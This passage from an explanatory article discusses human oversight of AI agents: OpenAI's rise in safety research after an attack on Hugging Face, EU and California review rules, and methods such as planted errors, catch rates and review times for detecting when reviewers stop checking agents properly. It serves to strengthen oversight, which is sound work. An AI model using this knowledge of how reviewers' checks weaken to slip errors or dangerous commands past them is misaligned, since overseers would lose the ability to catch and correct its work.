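Incidents can quickly lead firms to put more effort into oversight. The working time OpenAI's researchers spent on safety and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) rose by 77 per cent between January and September 2026, and the increase sped up significantly after the attack on Hugging Face in July. New hires and researchers who changed fields both contributed. Only part of this research concerns the oversight of agents at work, but the increase shows that a company under competitive pressure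 can still move people towards safety. The effect may not last, because a firm could find the same effort hard to justify after two years without an incident.

Laws can keep oversight in place after people have forgotten an incident. The EU and California can require a person to oversee a system or corroborate a dismissal, however accurate the AI becomes. But such a requirement doesn't ensure that the person pays attention, and a law that made people approve every action could cause the fatigue it was meant to prevent. Anthropic argues that rules should focus on whether people can monitor agents and intervene effectively, instead of prescribing how they do it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but the experiment with dangerous commands supports its argument.

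### What would show erosion

When people check agents' work less, a firm needs to test both the people and the agents to tell whether the drop is justified or the people have become less able to check. No single measurement is enough, because many of them move in the same direction in both cases. For example, reviewers override fewer outputs when the agent improves and also when they stop reading.

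| Measurement over time | Agents have improved and reviewers have kept their skill | Reviewers have become worse |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides per 100 outputs | Falls | Falls |
| Catch rate on planted errors of fixed difficulty | Steady | Falls |
| Score on the same kind of work without AI | Steady | Falls |
| Review time for equally complex work | Steady | Often falls |
| Errors per 100 outputs in a careful audit | Falls | Steady or rises, unless the agents also improve |

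The most direct test of whether oversight is weakening is to plant errors in the agents' work and count how many the reviewers catch. A firm needs two sets of planted errors to tell whether its reviewers have got worse or the agents' mistakes have changed. One set should stay at the same difficulty from year to year, and the other should come from mistakes that current agents have recently made. If reviewers catch as many of the first set as before but fewer of the second, their skill has held up and the agents' errors have become harder to find. The firm should then give them better tools or more specialised colleagues, because more practice at the old work would not help much.

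To detect a fall in the catch rate from 60 to 45 per cent, a firm would need to plant about 180 errors in each period. At 30 a month, testing would take six months before the decline and six months after it. A small firm could share a set of test errors with others in its industry, provided that no reviewer saw the same error twice.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching what reviewers do as well. A reviewer may have stopped checking properly if she spends the same time on reviews as the agents' work becomes more complicated, or if she stops asking for more information when the stakes rise. In Claude Code, it would help to know how many of the agents' mistakes new and experienced users catch, and how long they take to notice them. A user who interrupts within a minute of a mistake is clearly monitoring the agent, but one who interrupts an hour later may have been away when it happened.

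For recruitment, a firm can count how many of its reviewers have done the underlying work without AI in the past year and how many juniors will be ready to replace those close to retirement. From these counts, it would see a shortage of reviewers years before the catch rate fell.

Reviewers may change their behaviour once they know what the firm is measuring. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that a firm could use the data to judge performance. A reviewer can raise their override rate by changing correct outputs, or their review time by leaving a document open while doing something else.
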